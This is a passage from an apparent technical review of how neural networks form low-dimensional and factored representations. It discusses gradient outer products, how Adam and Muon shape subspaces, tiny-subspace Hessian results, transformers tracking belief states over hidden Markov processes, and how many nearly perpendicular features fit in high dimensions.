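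They reproduced the pattern in a toy model of 150 points around a circle, in which each point's vector is similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Keeping only the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix produced both the ripples and the ringing. The calculation is the same as for the months, but the similarities come from what the task requires rather than from word counts. In a second simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their neighbours and repelled all the others, and settled into similar ripples. These models show that the shape is a good use of few dimensions, but not that gradient descent found it in Claude for that reason.

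Later layers also use the extra dimensions. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to align it, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product between the two is then largest when the line is nearly full. In a single dimension this rotation would be impossible, and the product of count and width would just keep growing. One fixed rotation matrix works for every count because the whole curve lies in the same flat subspace.

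In the first layer, the output of each main counting head lies almost along a single line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. Five of these heads together account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

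## How weight updates follow directions already in use

Word statistics and task demands can explain which shapes would be useful to a model, but gradient descent still has to produce them through a series of weight updates. It computes each update from activations the model already produces, so most of the later learning may happen along directions that are strong early in training. The model could then end up using only a few subspaces.

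This argument involves activation space, where a point represents one token, and weight space, where a point is an entire model, with one coordinate per weight. A flat subspace in one does not automatically produce a flat subspace in the other.

### Updates as outer products

Take a layer that multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W to give y = Wx. Let e be the error signal, which lists how fast the loss rises with each entry of y. Since yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, the loss rises with the weight Wᵢⱼ at the rate eᵢxⱼ. The table of all these products is the outer product exᵀ, and over a batch of N tokens the gradient is

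G = (1/N) Σₙ eₙxₙᵀ.

Every row of G is a weighted sum of activations, and every column is a weighted sum of error signals. If a direction v is perpendicular to every activation in the batch, then Gv = 0, and the gradient step does not change Wv, the layer's response to v. The layer therefore cannot learn a new response to v unless some batch contains an activation with a component along v.

Strong directions also receive larger updates. Suppose a layer sees the four activations (±2, ±0.2) and has to reproduce them. Its 2 × 2 weight matrix starts at zero and the loss is ½‖Wx − x‖², so the error signal is Wx − x. Averaging over the four activations gives

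G = (W − I)C, with C = diag(4, 0.04).

The gradient along the first axis starts 100 times as large as the gradient along the second. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error along the first axis and 0.4 per cent along the second. After 10 steps the layer reproduces 99.4 per cent of the first coordinate and 3.9 per cent of the second, so its outputs lie almost exactly on a line. The second coordinate takes about 1,000 steps to reach 98 per cent.

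The outer-product form also links the two spaces. After a step of size η, the layer's output for any activation x′ changes by

−(η/N) Σₙ eₙ(xₙ·x′).

The change in a layer's output points along the error signals and is largest for input activations that resemble those in the batch. If we ignore the final normalisation, the error signal just before the unembedding is a weighted sum of the unembedding's rows, with each row weighted by its token's predicted probability minus its actual probability. Updates to the last layers therefore push the residual stream along directions the unembedding already uses.

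### How a few directions could take over

Stacking layers strengthens the effect. In a two-layer linear network, y = W₂W₁x, the gradient for W₂ contains W₁x and the gradient for W₁ contains W₂ᵀe, where e is the output error. The second layer therefore learns only from directions that the first layer passes on, and the first layer receives errors only through directions that the second layer uses. As a result, a direction that starts small grows at a rate proportional to its current size, which is why the simplified word2vec model learns one eigenvector at a time.

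A similar loop appeared in a training run of a language model the size of GPT-2 Small. The token "the" made up 3.4 per cent of the text, and its random initial embedding had a value of −3.7 in one of the 768 coordinates. The first training step lowered that coordinate in the unembedding vectors of tokens that often follow "the", which tend to be common tokens. By the second step, the MLPs were pushing 98 per cent of activations further in the negative direction. After 600 steps the coordinate represented the model's uncertainty, and an activation lying entirely along it led the model to predict tokens at roughly their overall frequencies. With a different starting value, another coordinate would probably have taken this role.

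In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that this kind of agreement is general, with activations, weights and gradients aligning with each other in most hidden layers. They argue that the alignment depends on a balance between gradient noise and regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

This mechanism needs activations that are already spread unevenly over directions. If activations and errors were spread evenly over all directions, weight updates would not favour any of them.

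### Lopsided activations

The activations of many tokens, placed side by side in a matrix, usually have a low stable rank, which means that one direction holds much of their total squared length. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves that the stable rank stays below a small constant, however wide the layer, in several idealised cases, including the first hidden layer of an ordinary network with random inputs and transformer blocks with random initial weights. In a training run of NanoGPT, a small public language model, the stable rank inside the MLPs stayed far below its maximum of 3,072.

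Much of this follows from ReLU turning negative numbers into zero, which gives its outputs a positive average. If the input to each neuron is an independent standard normal number, the output averages 0.40 and its mean square is 0.5. The shared average then holds 0.40²/0.5, or 32 per cent, of the squared length, and the stable rank is about 3.1 in any wide layer. Repeated tokens have a similar effect on a transformer's first layer. If one token makes up 4 per cent of the text and all embeddings have the same length, the stable rank is at most 25.

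In the ReLU example, subtracting the average leaves the other 68 per cent spread evenly over all the dimensions. So a low stable rank gives gradient descent an uneven starting point, but it isn't evidence of flat local patches, because it may mostly reflect where the activations are centred. A patch describes how activations vary around a centre.

### Optimisers that change the update

If gradient descent concentrates learning in strong directions, other optimisers should do so to different degrees. Muon, which was used to train DeepSeek-V4, sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, so every direction in the gradient receives an equal step. Adam instead rescales the update to each weight separately, dividing the weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry.

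For the two-dimensional example, the table shows how far the first step moves the layer along each direction, with a step size of 0.1. The calculation leaves out Muon's momentum. The last two columns repeat it with the activations rotated by 45 degrees.

| Optimiser | Strong direction | Weak direction | Strong, rotated | Weak, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
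| Muon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adam | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Muon treats both directions alike regardless of the coordinate axes, while Adam does so only when the directions lie along those axes. After the rotation, all four entries of the gradient have the same sign, so Adam's first step goes entirely into the strong direction.

Adam can also change a layer's response to directions that no activation uses. If every activation entering the layer is a multiple of (2, 1), each row of the weight gradient is too, so gradient descent and Muon don't change the layer's response to the perpendicular direction (1, −2). Adam's first step has rows proportional to (1, 1), which changes that response. The strict form of the outer-product argument therefore doesn't hold for Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models.

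### Muon and batch size

Davis and Drusvyatskiy give a condition under which equal steps help. They define the nuclear rank of a gradient as the square of the sum of its singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. When the gradient's nuclear rank exceeds the stable rank of the incoming activations, Muon's update without momentum has a larger guaranteed fall in the loss than gradient descent. In the two-dimensional example, both numbers are close to 1 at the start. After nine steps of gradient descent, the strong direction has nearly converged, the remaining gradient is about equal in both directions, and its nuclear rank has risen to 2. Gradients in the NanoGPT run also had large nuclear ranks.

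A model can lose its simple structure when weak directions are learned faster. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a linear network to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, with a separate layer for each format. Every pair of formats used the same mapping of four numbers and shared a 64 × 64 hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small batches) also solved the unseen pairs, and its hidden layer ended up with a rank of about 4. The network trained with Muon's update without momentum fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank (a count of the directions that carry substantial weight).

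This is the clearest evidence here that the update rule can produce low-dimensional structure when the data and architecture stay the same. However, it comes from a linear network and shows low rank in a weight matrix rather than in representations. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares representations in a model where they have only two dimensions, and finds that Muon spreads them more evenly than Adam at the same loss.

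*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the gradient noise from small batches can bring back learning in sequence under Muon. Its model adds noise with standard deviation σ to a gradient component g and then takes the sign, which gives an average of erf(g/(σ√2)). This average is 0.08 for g = 0.1σ and 0.16 for g = 0.2σ, so when noise dominates, doubling the gradient roughly doubles the average step, as in gradient descent. When the gradient is several times larger than the noise, doubling it makes almost no difference.

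The derivation covers only linear networks trained without momentum, but Jacobs and Burkholz also found that smaller batches lowered the effective rank of representations in vision and language models. Finding low-dimensional subspaces in a Muon-trained model would therefore be weak evidence against the amplification argument unless the batches were large.

### Adam and the coordinate axes

Adam's dependence on the axes has a visible effect in trained transformers. The residual stream's coordinates should have no special meaning, but some take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. A typical layer of this model had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates.

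Elhage and colleagues measured outliers in the residual stream with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, outliers still appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations. By elimination, they suspected that the Adam optimizer caused the outliers.

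Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly on a 12-million-parameter model in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near 0, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) keeps Adam but rotates the gradients before calculating their averages, which also effectively removes the outliers.

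At a larger scale, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, prevented outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by using the Muon optimiser, a different normalisation layer and an extra projection of the embeddings. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the effect of the optimiser must be separated from that of the architectural changes.

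Adam therefore influences which axes a model uses. This doesn't determine whether the model has flat subspaces, because rotating a subspace changes neither its flatness nor its dimension. A few huge outlier coordinates can still distort measurements by dominating the variance that PCA and similar methods capture.

### Does training happen in a tiny subspace?

Other research uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, to look for low-dimensional structure in weight space as a whole. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along them.

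In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained image classifiers on two datasets with ten classes each. Early in training, nearly all of the gradient's squared length moved into the span of the ten Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This subspace changed little over long periods, whereas the span of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. A small gradient descent step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, so a step restricted to the top ten directions should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly within this subspace.

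Researchers later tested this by removing part of each update. They trained an MLP on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 small photographs and a transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences. Once a running average of the share of the gradient's length in the steep subspace exceeded 0.95, they continued training in one of two ways, recalculating the subspace at every step. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update inside the steep subspace, but training worked as well as before when they removed that part and kept the small remainder. At the switch, the convolutional network was at about 53 per cent training accuracy and the transformer at 69 per cent, so both still had plenty of room to improve.

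The alignment came from the noise of small batches. It vanished almost at once when the researchers switched to the gradient of the full dataset with a small step size, and it returned when they switched back. A loss shaped like a long valley, such as ½(400x² + y²) with x across the valley and y along it, shows why. If noise has pushed the model to x = 0.02 while y = 1, the gradient is (8, 1), so more than 98 per cent of its squared length points across the valley. But 86 per cent of the remaining loss comes from the y term. Steps across the valley undo the latest push from the noise, and the next batch then pushes the model away again.

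*BSFA* (2025) also found that rescaling the part of each update that lies in steep directions hardly affected training speed, while rescaling the rest changed it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several workers train copies of a model and periodically average them. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the steep subspace matters mainly for how the curvature changes.

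This rules out the steepest directions as the place where learning happens, but learning could still happen in another small subspace. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose subspaces according to how differences in a small network's initial weights affect its final weights. Training worked in about 300 well-chosen dimensions, but needed about 4,000 when they were taken from the directions in which training leaves initial differences almost unchanged.

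### Convex subspaces and local regressions

One speculative explanation for linear representations builds on the tiny-subspace results. It holds that gradient descent is a weak optimiser that makes good progress only on smooth, nearly convex problems (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). A large network contains very many overlapping subspaces of weights, and in a few of them the problem happens to be close to convex and linear, so training succeeds there. The rest contribute random noise that largely averages out. On this view, we find linear representations because they were the only ones gradient descent could reach.

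The hypothesis predicts that training stays in roughly the same subspace throughout, with stable leading eigenvectors of the gradients and the Hessian. It also predicts that some subspaces already perform fairly well at initialisation, and that it might be possible to find the useful ones early and discard the others with little loss in performance. The last two predictions resemble the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large untrained network already contains a small subnetwork close to a good solution.

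This argument has a gap, because a loss can be convex in the weights while the activations lie on a curve. For example, fitting a linear output layer with squared loss is a convex problem even when its inputs are fixed points on a circle. Nearly convex training would therefore not be enough to explain linear features.

Vaintrob's argument in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* starts from activation space, with assumptions about low-dimensional feature subspaces, smooth data and nearly linear maps between layers. It also assumes that many weight updates affect only a small group of similar inputs. This last assumption comes from viewing a ReLU network as taking the maximum of several linear functions. For example, in f(x) = max(x, 2x − 3), raising 2x − 3 by 0.1 changes the result only for x above 2.9.

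Vaintrob argues that an update concerns a small group of inputs within one feature subspace. If the data is smooth, these inputs lie on a nearly flat patch where the function to learn is nearly linear, so learning it is approximately linear regression. Vaintrob therefore predicts that a network should behave like a collection of different regressions at different scales, with some non-linear learning at every scale, but is not confident that this account is correct.

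This argument assumes the subspaces exist, so it cannot explain where they come from. Vaintrob notes that without them the idea of a local group makes little sense, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all far apart. The argument could, however, explain why learning within existing subspaces stays simple.

The assumption that updates are local is also doubtful for some layers. An update based on x changes the output for x′ in proportion to x·x′. For the independent ReLU activations described earlier, the cosine between two random activations is about 0.32, so an update for one input changes the output for an unrelated input by about a third as much. Updates to the weights that feed a ReLU neuron can be more local, since they affect the output only for inputs that activate the neuron.

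### Structure that drifts during training

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) partially test both ideas in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*. They trained a transformer with about 500,000 parameters to copy, reverse, sort and add digits. They then trained it on a single task until it forgot another, and retrained it on the original mixture for up to 100 steps. For each task, they collected gradients from many small batches and found the main directions in weight space along which these gradients varied. These directions span a "task plane", which had an effective rank of only 2 to 8.

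The task plane's overlap with its initial position fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 in 100 steps, still far above the overlap of random subspaces. Ordinary gradient descent brought accuracy on the forgotten task back to 0.30. Accuracy reached only 0.10 when the researchers confined every step to the task plane measured at the start of recovery, and 0.07 when they used the plane from before the forgetting.

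A repeat of the experiment on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions. The subspace spanned by the first ten recovery steps held about 77 per cent of the total weight change. The task plane at the start of recovery held about 15 per cent, and the plane from before the forgetting held under 2 per cent.

But a model can't necessarily learn well in a subspace that contains most of the change. In the same LoRA experiments, gradient descent improved accuracy by 0.060 when unrestricted, by 0.052 when confined to the starting task plane, and by only 0.012 when confined to the subspace of the first ten steps. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko regard this test as artificial and draw no conclusions from it. Still, it conflicts with the small transformer result, where the fixed plane performed badly, so it is less certain that training in a fixed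 plane fails than that the task plane drifts.

Drift is evidence against a stable training subspace, although these experiments cover short recoveries rather than training from scratch. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) examines the 128 strongest directions among the columns of a gradient matrix in Pythia-160M. These columns are sums of error signals, by the outer-product formula. Subspaces computed from two halves of the same batch were 0.73 of the maximum distance apart, almost the same as the 0.74 between subspaces measured at different times. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible across the two halves. Much of the apparent movement was therefore sampling error, and a prediction of stability makes sense only for the reproducible directions.

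The drift counts less against Vaintrob's argument, because it also occurs in linear regression. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient starts almost entirely in the strong direction and is split about equally between the two directions after nine steps, although the activations and the task have not changed. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H and learning rate η, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko give the gradient after t steps as (I − ηH)ᵗg₀, which keeps the direction of the initial gradient g₀ only if g₀ is an eigenvector of H. The gradient can therefore drift in weight space while the subspaces in activation space stay fixed.

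A first-order approximation connects weight space to activation space. A small weight change δθ shifts the activation h at a given layer by approximately Dδθ, where the matrix D holds the derivatives of h with respect to the weights. For weight changes taken from the small transformer's recovery path, eight directions accounted for 72 to 98 per cent of the variance in the predicted shifts, depending on the layer.

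They also took a single gradient step on Qwen2.5-0.5B using true and false statements. The average shift in activations had a cosine of up to 0.58 with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, which is often used as a steering vector. Adding the shift to the unmodified model's activations raised accuracy by up to 10 points. With a step size ten times larger, the alignment collapsed. One update can therefore move activations along a direction that already separates two kinds of input, at least for this model and task.

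The evidence for low-rank updates is weaker in larger models. On Qwen2.5-3B, the gradients for the MLP weights had a clearly lower effective rank than random vectors put through the same procedure. On the 7B model, the two effective ranks were almost the same, so the apparent low rank could have come from the small number of batches.

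## Independent parts of the data stored in perpendicular subspaces

Low-rank updates could explain why a model uses few directions, but not why it would store different features in separate subspaces. Testing whether it does requires data with known parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built such data from five hidden processes and checked whether a small transformer stored each process in its own subspace. They also corrupted the data so that storing the processes separately made predictions worse.

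### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The experiment builds on Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, who trained transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at random and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state η. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

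η′ = ηTₓ / sum(ηTₓ),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix Tₓ is the probability of moving from state i to state j while emitting x.

Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version the five-part experiment uses, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The new state then emits its own token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. An observer starts with the belief (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Seeing A changes this to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and a second A changes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). If the second token is B instead, the belief becomes (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

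Three probabilities that add to one can vary in only two dimensions, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal in this triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues fitted a linear map from a transformer's final activations to the correct beliefs, and found the fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional stream. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the map sent every point to the centre, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

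Adam is not necessary for this. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 with stochastic gradient descent, and the error in the beliefs fell smoothly over most of 10 million steps. But in one run of 100 million steps, the error later rose again and seemed to level off, so the model may settle close to the correct beliefs without reaching them.

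### One joint code or one code per part

Suppose the data have two independent parts with two states each, and the observer gives the first state probability p in one part and q in the other. A joint code stores a probability for every combination of states: pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). These four numbers add up to one, so they lie in a three-dimensional space, and because they depend only on p and q, the possible beliefs form a curved surface in that space. A factored code stores p and q along two perpendicular directions, so the possible beliefs fill a flat square.

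The two codes hold the same information. Adding the first two joint probabilities gives p, so a linear probe can read each part from either code. To tell the codes apart, one has to count dimensions. With N parts of d states each, the joint code varies in dᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored code in N(d − 1):

| Parts with three states each | Joint code | Factored code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
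| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 8 | 6,560 | 16 |

A full joint code for twelve yes/no parts fills a 4,096-dimensional stream, whereas a factored code needs only twelve dimensions, even without packing features into nearly perpendicular directions.

The factored code loses information when beliefs about the parts are correlated. If the observer knows that both parts are in the same state but not which one, p and q are both 0.5, as they would be if the parts were unrelated. The parts may still influence one another, as long as they are conditionally independent, meaning that once the observer has seen the tokens so far, learning the state of one part would reveal nothing more about the others.

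### Five processes behind one token

The five-part data combine three Mess3 processes with two copies of a process called Bloch Walk. One quantum bit is enough to simulate Bloch Walk, and the observer's knowledge of its state can be represented as a point in a disc, so this knowledge also varies in two dimensions. At each step, each Mess3 process emits one of three sub-tokens and each Bloch Walk emits one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations has its own token number. For example, the sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0 become token 92. The transformer receives only this number and starts with a random embedding for each token, so nothing in its input indicates that there are five parts.

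If the model used a factored code, its activations would lie in five perpendicular two-dimensional subspaces and form a triangle or a disc in each. A joint code would spread them over 242 dimensions, about 136 of which would be needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance.

The main model had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. The researchers trained it with Adam on sequences of eight tokens, without a penalty on large weights. At the start, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variance at the output of the last block. This number fell below the factored prediction early in training and then settled at 11. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about all five parts.

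A 120-dimensional stream cannot hold the full joint code, so the researchers also trained wider models. Even with 480 dimensions, the activations were close to the factored prediction, so lack of space did not force the result. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference either. In another run, each part's sub-token affected how the next part behaved, so the parts were dependent but still conditionally independent. The model in that run settled at 10 dimensions.

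The researchers found each part's subspace by varying that part's sub-tokens while holding the other four sequences fixed, subtracting the average activation for each fixed setting, and applying PCA. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they shared few directions. Even if the two numbers were equal, the subspaces might not be perpendicular, though the researchers treat equality as a sign that they are. Two lines at 45 degrees, for example, also span two dimensions.

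Their second measure, which is better suited to angles, averages the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. This overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the two leading directions of each part, which hold most of the belief geometry. The subspaces overlapped substantially in the untrained network, so training did separate them. A low final overlap alone would not show this, because two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of about 0.02.

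Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time without attention, showed a weaker form of the same pattern. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions also needed about 10 of them to capture 95 per cent of the variance, but a network with 64 dimensions needed about 16. The tendency to separate parts is therefore not unique to transformers, though the architecture seems to affect how clearly it appears.

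### What the output layer already demands

The softmax could account for much of the result on independent parts. When the parts are independent, the probability of a token is the product of its five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per part. Three of the parts have three possible sub-tokens, which allow two dimensions of variation each, and the other two have four, which allow three each. Apart from a shared constant, the correct logits therefore vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. The researchers counted dimensions at the output of the last block, just before the final normalisation and the unembedding. Any accurate model would need only about 12 dimensions there, whichever algorithm trained it, and any further dimensions could hold only information not used in the prediction.

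The separation also appears in the embedding matrix, at the other end of the network. After training, this matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values, and its leading directions grouped tokens by their sub-tokens. Word statistics could explain this, because the rate at which two tokens occur together at any fixed distance is a product of one factor for each part, as in the yes/no attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues.

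But transformers also represent beliefs that they don't need to predict the next token. In Ray, Riechers and Shai's *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, each sequence came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. Beliefs about the six hidden states vary in five dimensions, while the probabilities of the three tokens vary in only two. A linear map from the activations after the third of four blocks accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the beliefs, against about 45 per cent for an untrained network. The output layer cannot be the direct cause of the three extra dimensions.

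Shai and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024 with a process in which many different beliefs lead to the same next-token probabilities. The final layer did not hold the full geometry of the beliefs, but the activations of all layers together did. So the softmax can explain what remains at the end of the network better than it explains what the middle layers contain.

Generalisation may be another reason to separate the parts. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 432 can form about 10²¹ sequences, so the model has to apply what it learns about each part to combinations it has never seen. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study this requirement for image models in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They assume that gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each yes/no concept on some combinations of concepts. They also require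 the classifiers to work on all the other combinations, and to give the same probabilities whichever valid training set was used. They prove that an image's representation must then be a sum of one part per concept, and that the changes in representation from switching different concepts must be perpendicular. Requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation, and real image models only partly had the predicted structure. Still, the proof suggests that perpendicular parts may be necessary for this kind of generalisation, rather than only a side effect of the training algorithm.

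### When separate subspaces cost accuracy

When the parts are independent, the factored code is both smaller and lossless, so there is no reason for a model to use another code. In the more informative runs, the researchers added noise by replacing a token with a random one with probability ε, without marking the replacement. They tried eight values of ε from 0 to 0.5.

The noise makes beliefs about the parts correlated because it replaces either the whole token or none of it. For example, suppose there are two parts, each with two equally likely states, and each token names both states correctly unless the noise replaces it. With ε = 0.5, a token that names the first state of both parts raises the probability of that combination from 0.25 to 0.625, and the probability of the first state in each part alone from 0.5 to 0.75. A factored code stores only the two values of 0.75, and multiplying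 them gives 0.5625 for the combination instead of 0.625.

At every noise level, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Up to ε = 0.05, the models then stayed close to the factored prediction. From ε = 0.1 upwards, the variance gradually spread over more dimensions, and at high noise the models clearly moved away from the factored code as they learned to use the correlations. Even then, the final spread of the variance looked more like a factored code's than a joint one's.

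The models therefore start with the number of dimensions that a factored code needs, but stay there only when the noise is low. Staying there is weak evidence that training favours a factored code, because when noise replaces one token in a thousand, ignoring the correlations barely raises the loss, and the gradient towards a different solution is small. The early stage at high noise is stronger evidence. An ideal predictor would need more dimensions at that noise level, so neither the output layer nor the data alone explains why training first passes through a solution with about 10 dimensions.

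*Transformers learn factored representations* attributes this stage to an inductive bias of the architecture towards factoring. A more general bias could also produce it, because gradient descent tends to learn large effects before small ones, as it does with the eigenvectors in the simplified word2vec model. In the two-part example, the large effects concern single parts, since a token moves the belief about each part by 0.25, while the correlation changes the probability of the combination by only 0.0625. A run in which the correlations between parts were the stronger signal would help to separate the two explanations, but none of the runs tested this.

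Transformers trained on ordinary text also learn simple statistics first. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that they learn interactions among few tokens early in training and interactions among more tokens later. A factored code would be a natural early stage of this process, since it describes each part but leaves out the correlations between them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that these only happen to be simple.

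The evidence from the noisy runs is also less detailed than the evidence from the clean ones. It is only a count of the dimensions the activations fill, and activations that fill ten dimensions need not be split into five perpendicular planes. Measuring the angles between the parts' subspaces during the first few hundred steps would show whether the early solution is factored or just low-dimensional.

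### Subspaces that depend on the context

The factored code described so far is global, because each part has the same subspace in every context. The two-source data of Ray and colleagues show how a subspace could become local. If w is the probability that the first source produced the sequence, the belief is

η = (wη₁, (1 − w)η₂),

where η₁ and η₂ are the beliefs about the hidden states within each source. Each source has its own block of coordinates, and that block shrinks as the source becomes less likely.

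Two biased coins illustrate how quickly this happens. If one lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, a sequence with five more heads than tails has an 88 per cent probability of coming from the first coin. With richer sources, the second block would then be at 12 per cent of its full size. Once the context makes clear which source produced it, nearly all the variation lies in that source's subspace. The trained transformer's activations followed this pattern, filling fewer dimensions in contexts that clearly favoured one source.

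If different kinds of text act like separate sources, this would produce flat patches that each describe only some contexts, similar to the regions Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama and Gemma. This explanation remains a hypothesis for those models. Ray and colleagues found that the low-dimensional form emerged most cleanly when the initial weights were small, so it depends partly on how training starts. They also note that a model could instead store the same information with a full-sized subspace for each source and a separate record of w.

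### From artificial tokens to text

Real text doesn't come with a list of its hidden parts to compare with a model's activations, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to generated text. While Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight SAE directions at each token. The active direction usually stayed the same and occasionally changed to a neighbour on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on the resulting text imperfectly represented the belief about which direction was active, with a linear probe accounting for 49 per cent of the variance.

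Much of this came from recognising the eight directions rather than learning how they followed each other. A control model, trained on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached 41 per cent on the same documents. The experiment supports belief tracking in realistic text, but it planted only one variable, so it cannot test whether a model stores several variables in separate subspaces.

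*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that had not been planted there. The method had already recovered all five parts, without labels, in a toy model with the same kind of 432-token vocabulary. In Gemma it produced 13 candidate groups of SAE directions. For five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction in the group, and none of the three random control groups passed this test. Only one of the five also scored higher than every control when Levinson steered the model towards the corners of the shape. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, but a language model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text.

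## How many features fit, and what high dimensions give for free

The transformer trained on five independent processes needed only about ten perpendicular directions. A language model has to represent far more than five things, but a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. Many more fit if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

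Two vectors whose d entries are each set at random to 1/√d or −1/√d have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. This dot product is the sum of d terms, each 1/d or −1/d, which mostly cancel. It has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a typical pair is within about a degree of a right angle.

Large overlaps are rare. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound under which a pair's cosine exceeds μ in size with a probability of at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs among m vectors, so if m is below exp(dμ²/4), the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than one. At least one set of m vectors must then have no such pair. For d = 4,096, this argument guarantees room for the following numbers of directions:

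| Largest cosine allowed | Smallest angle | Directions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 4,096 |
| 0.10 | 84° | 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 81° | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 78° | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

By the more general Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a linear map can carry any m points into a space whose dimension grows only like log m, while changing every distance between them by at most a small percentage. Applying the lemma to m perpendicular vectors gives m vectors that are all nearly perpendicular to each other, whereas the calculation for a single pair shows only that most pairs are. The lemma does not show that training finds such an arrangement, or that a network could read the features back.

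Reading features back from an activation is harder because they interfere with each other. Suppose an activation is the sum of the directions of k active features, each with strength 1. The dot product of the activation with one feature's direction is that feature's strength plus the overlaps between its direction and those of the other active features. These overlaps have random signs and a typical size of 1/√d, so their sum is typically about √(k/d). With 64 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the noise on one reading is about 0.125.

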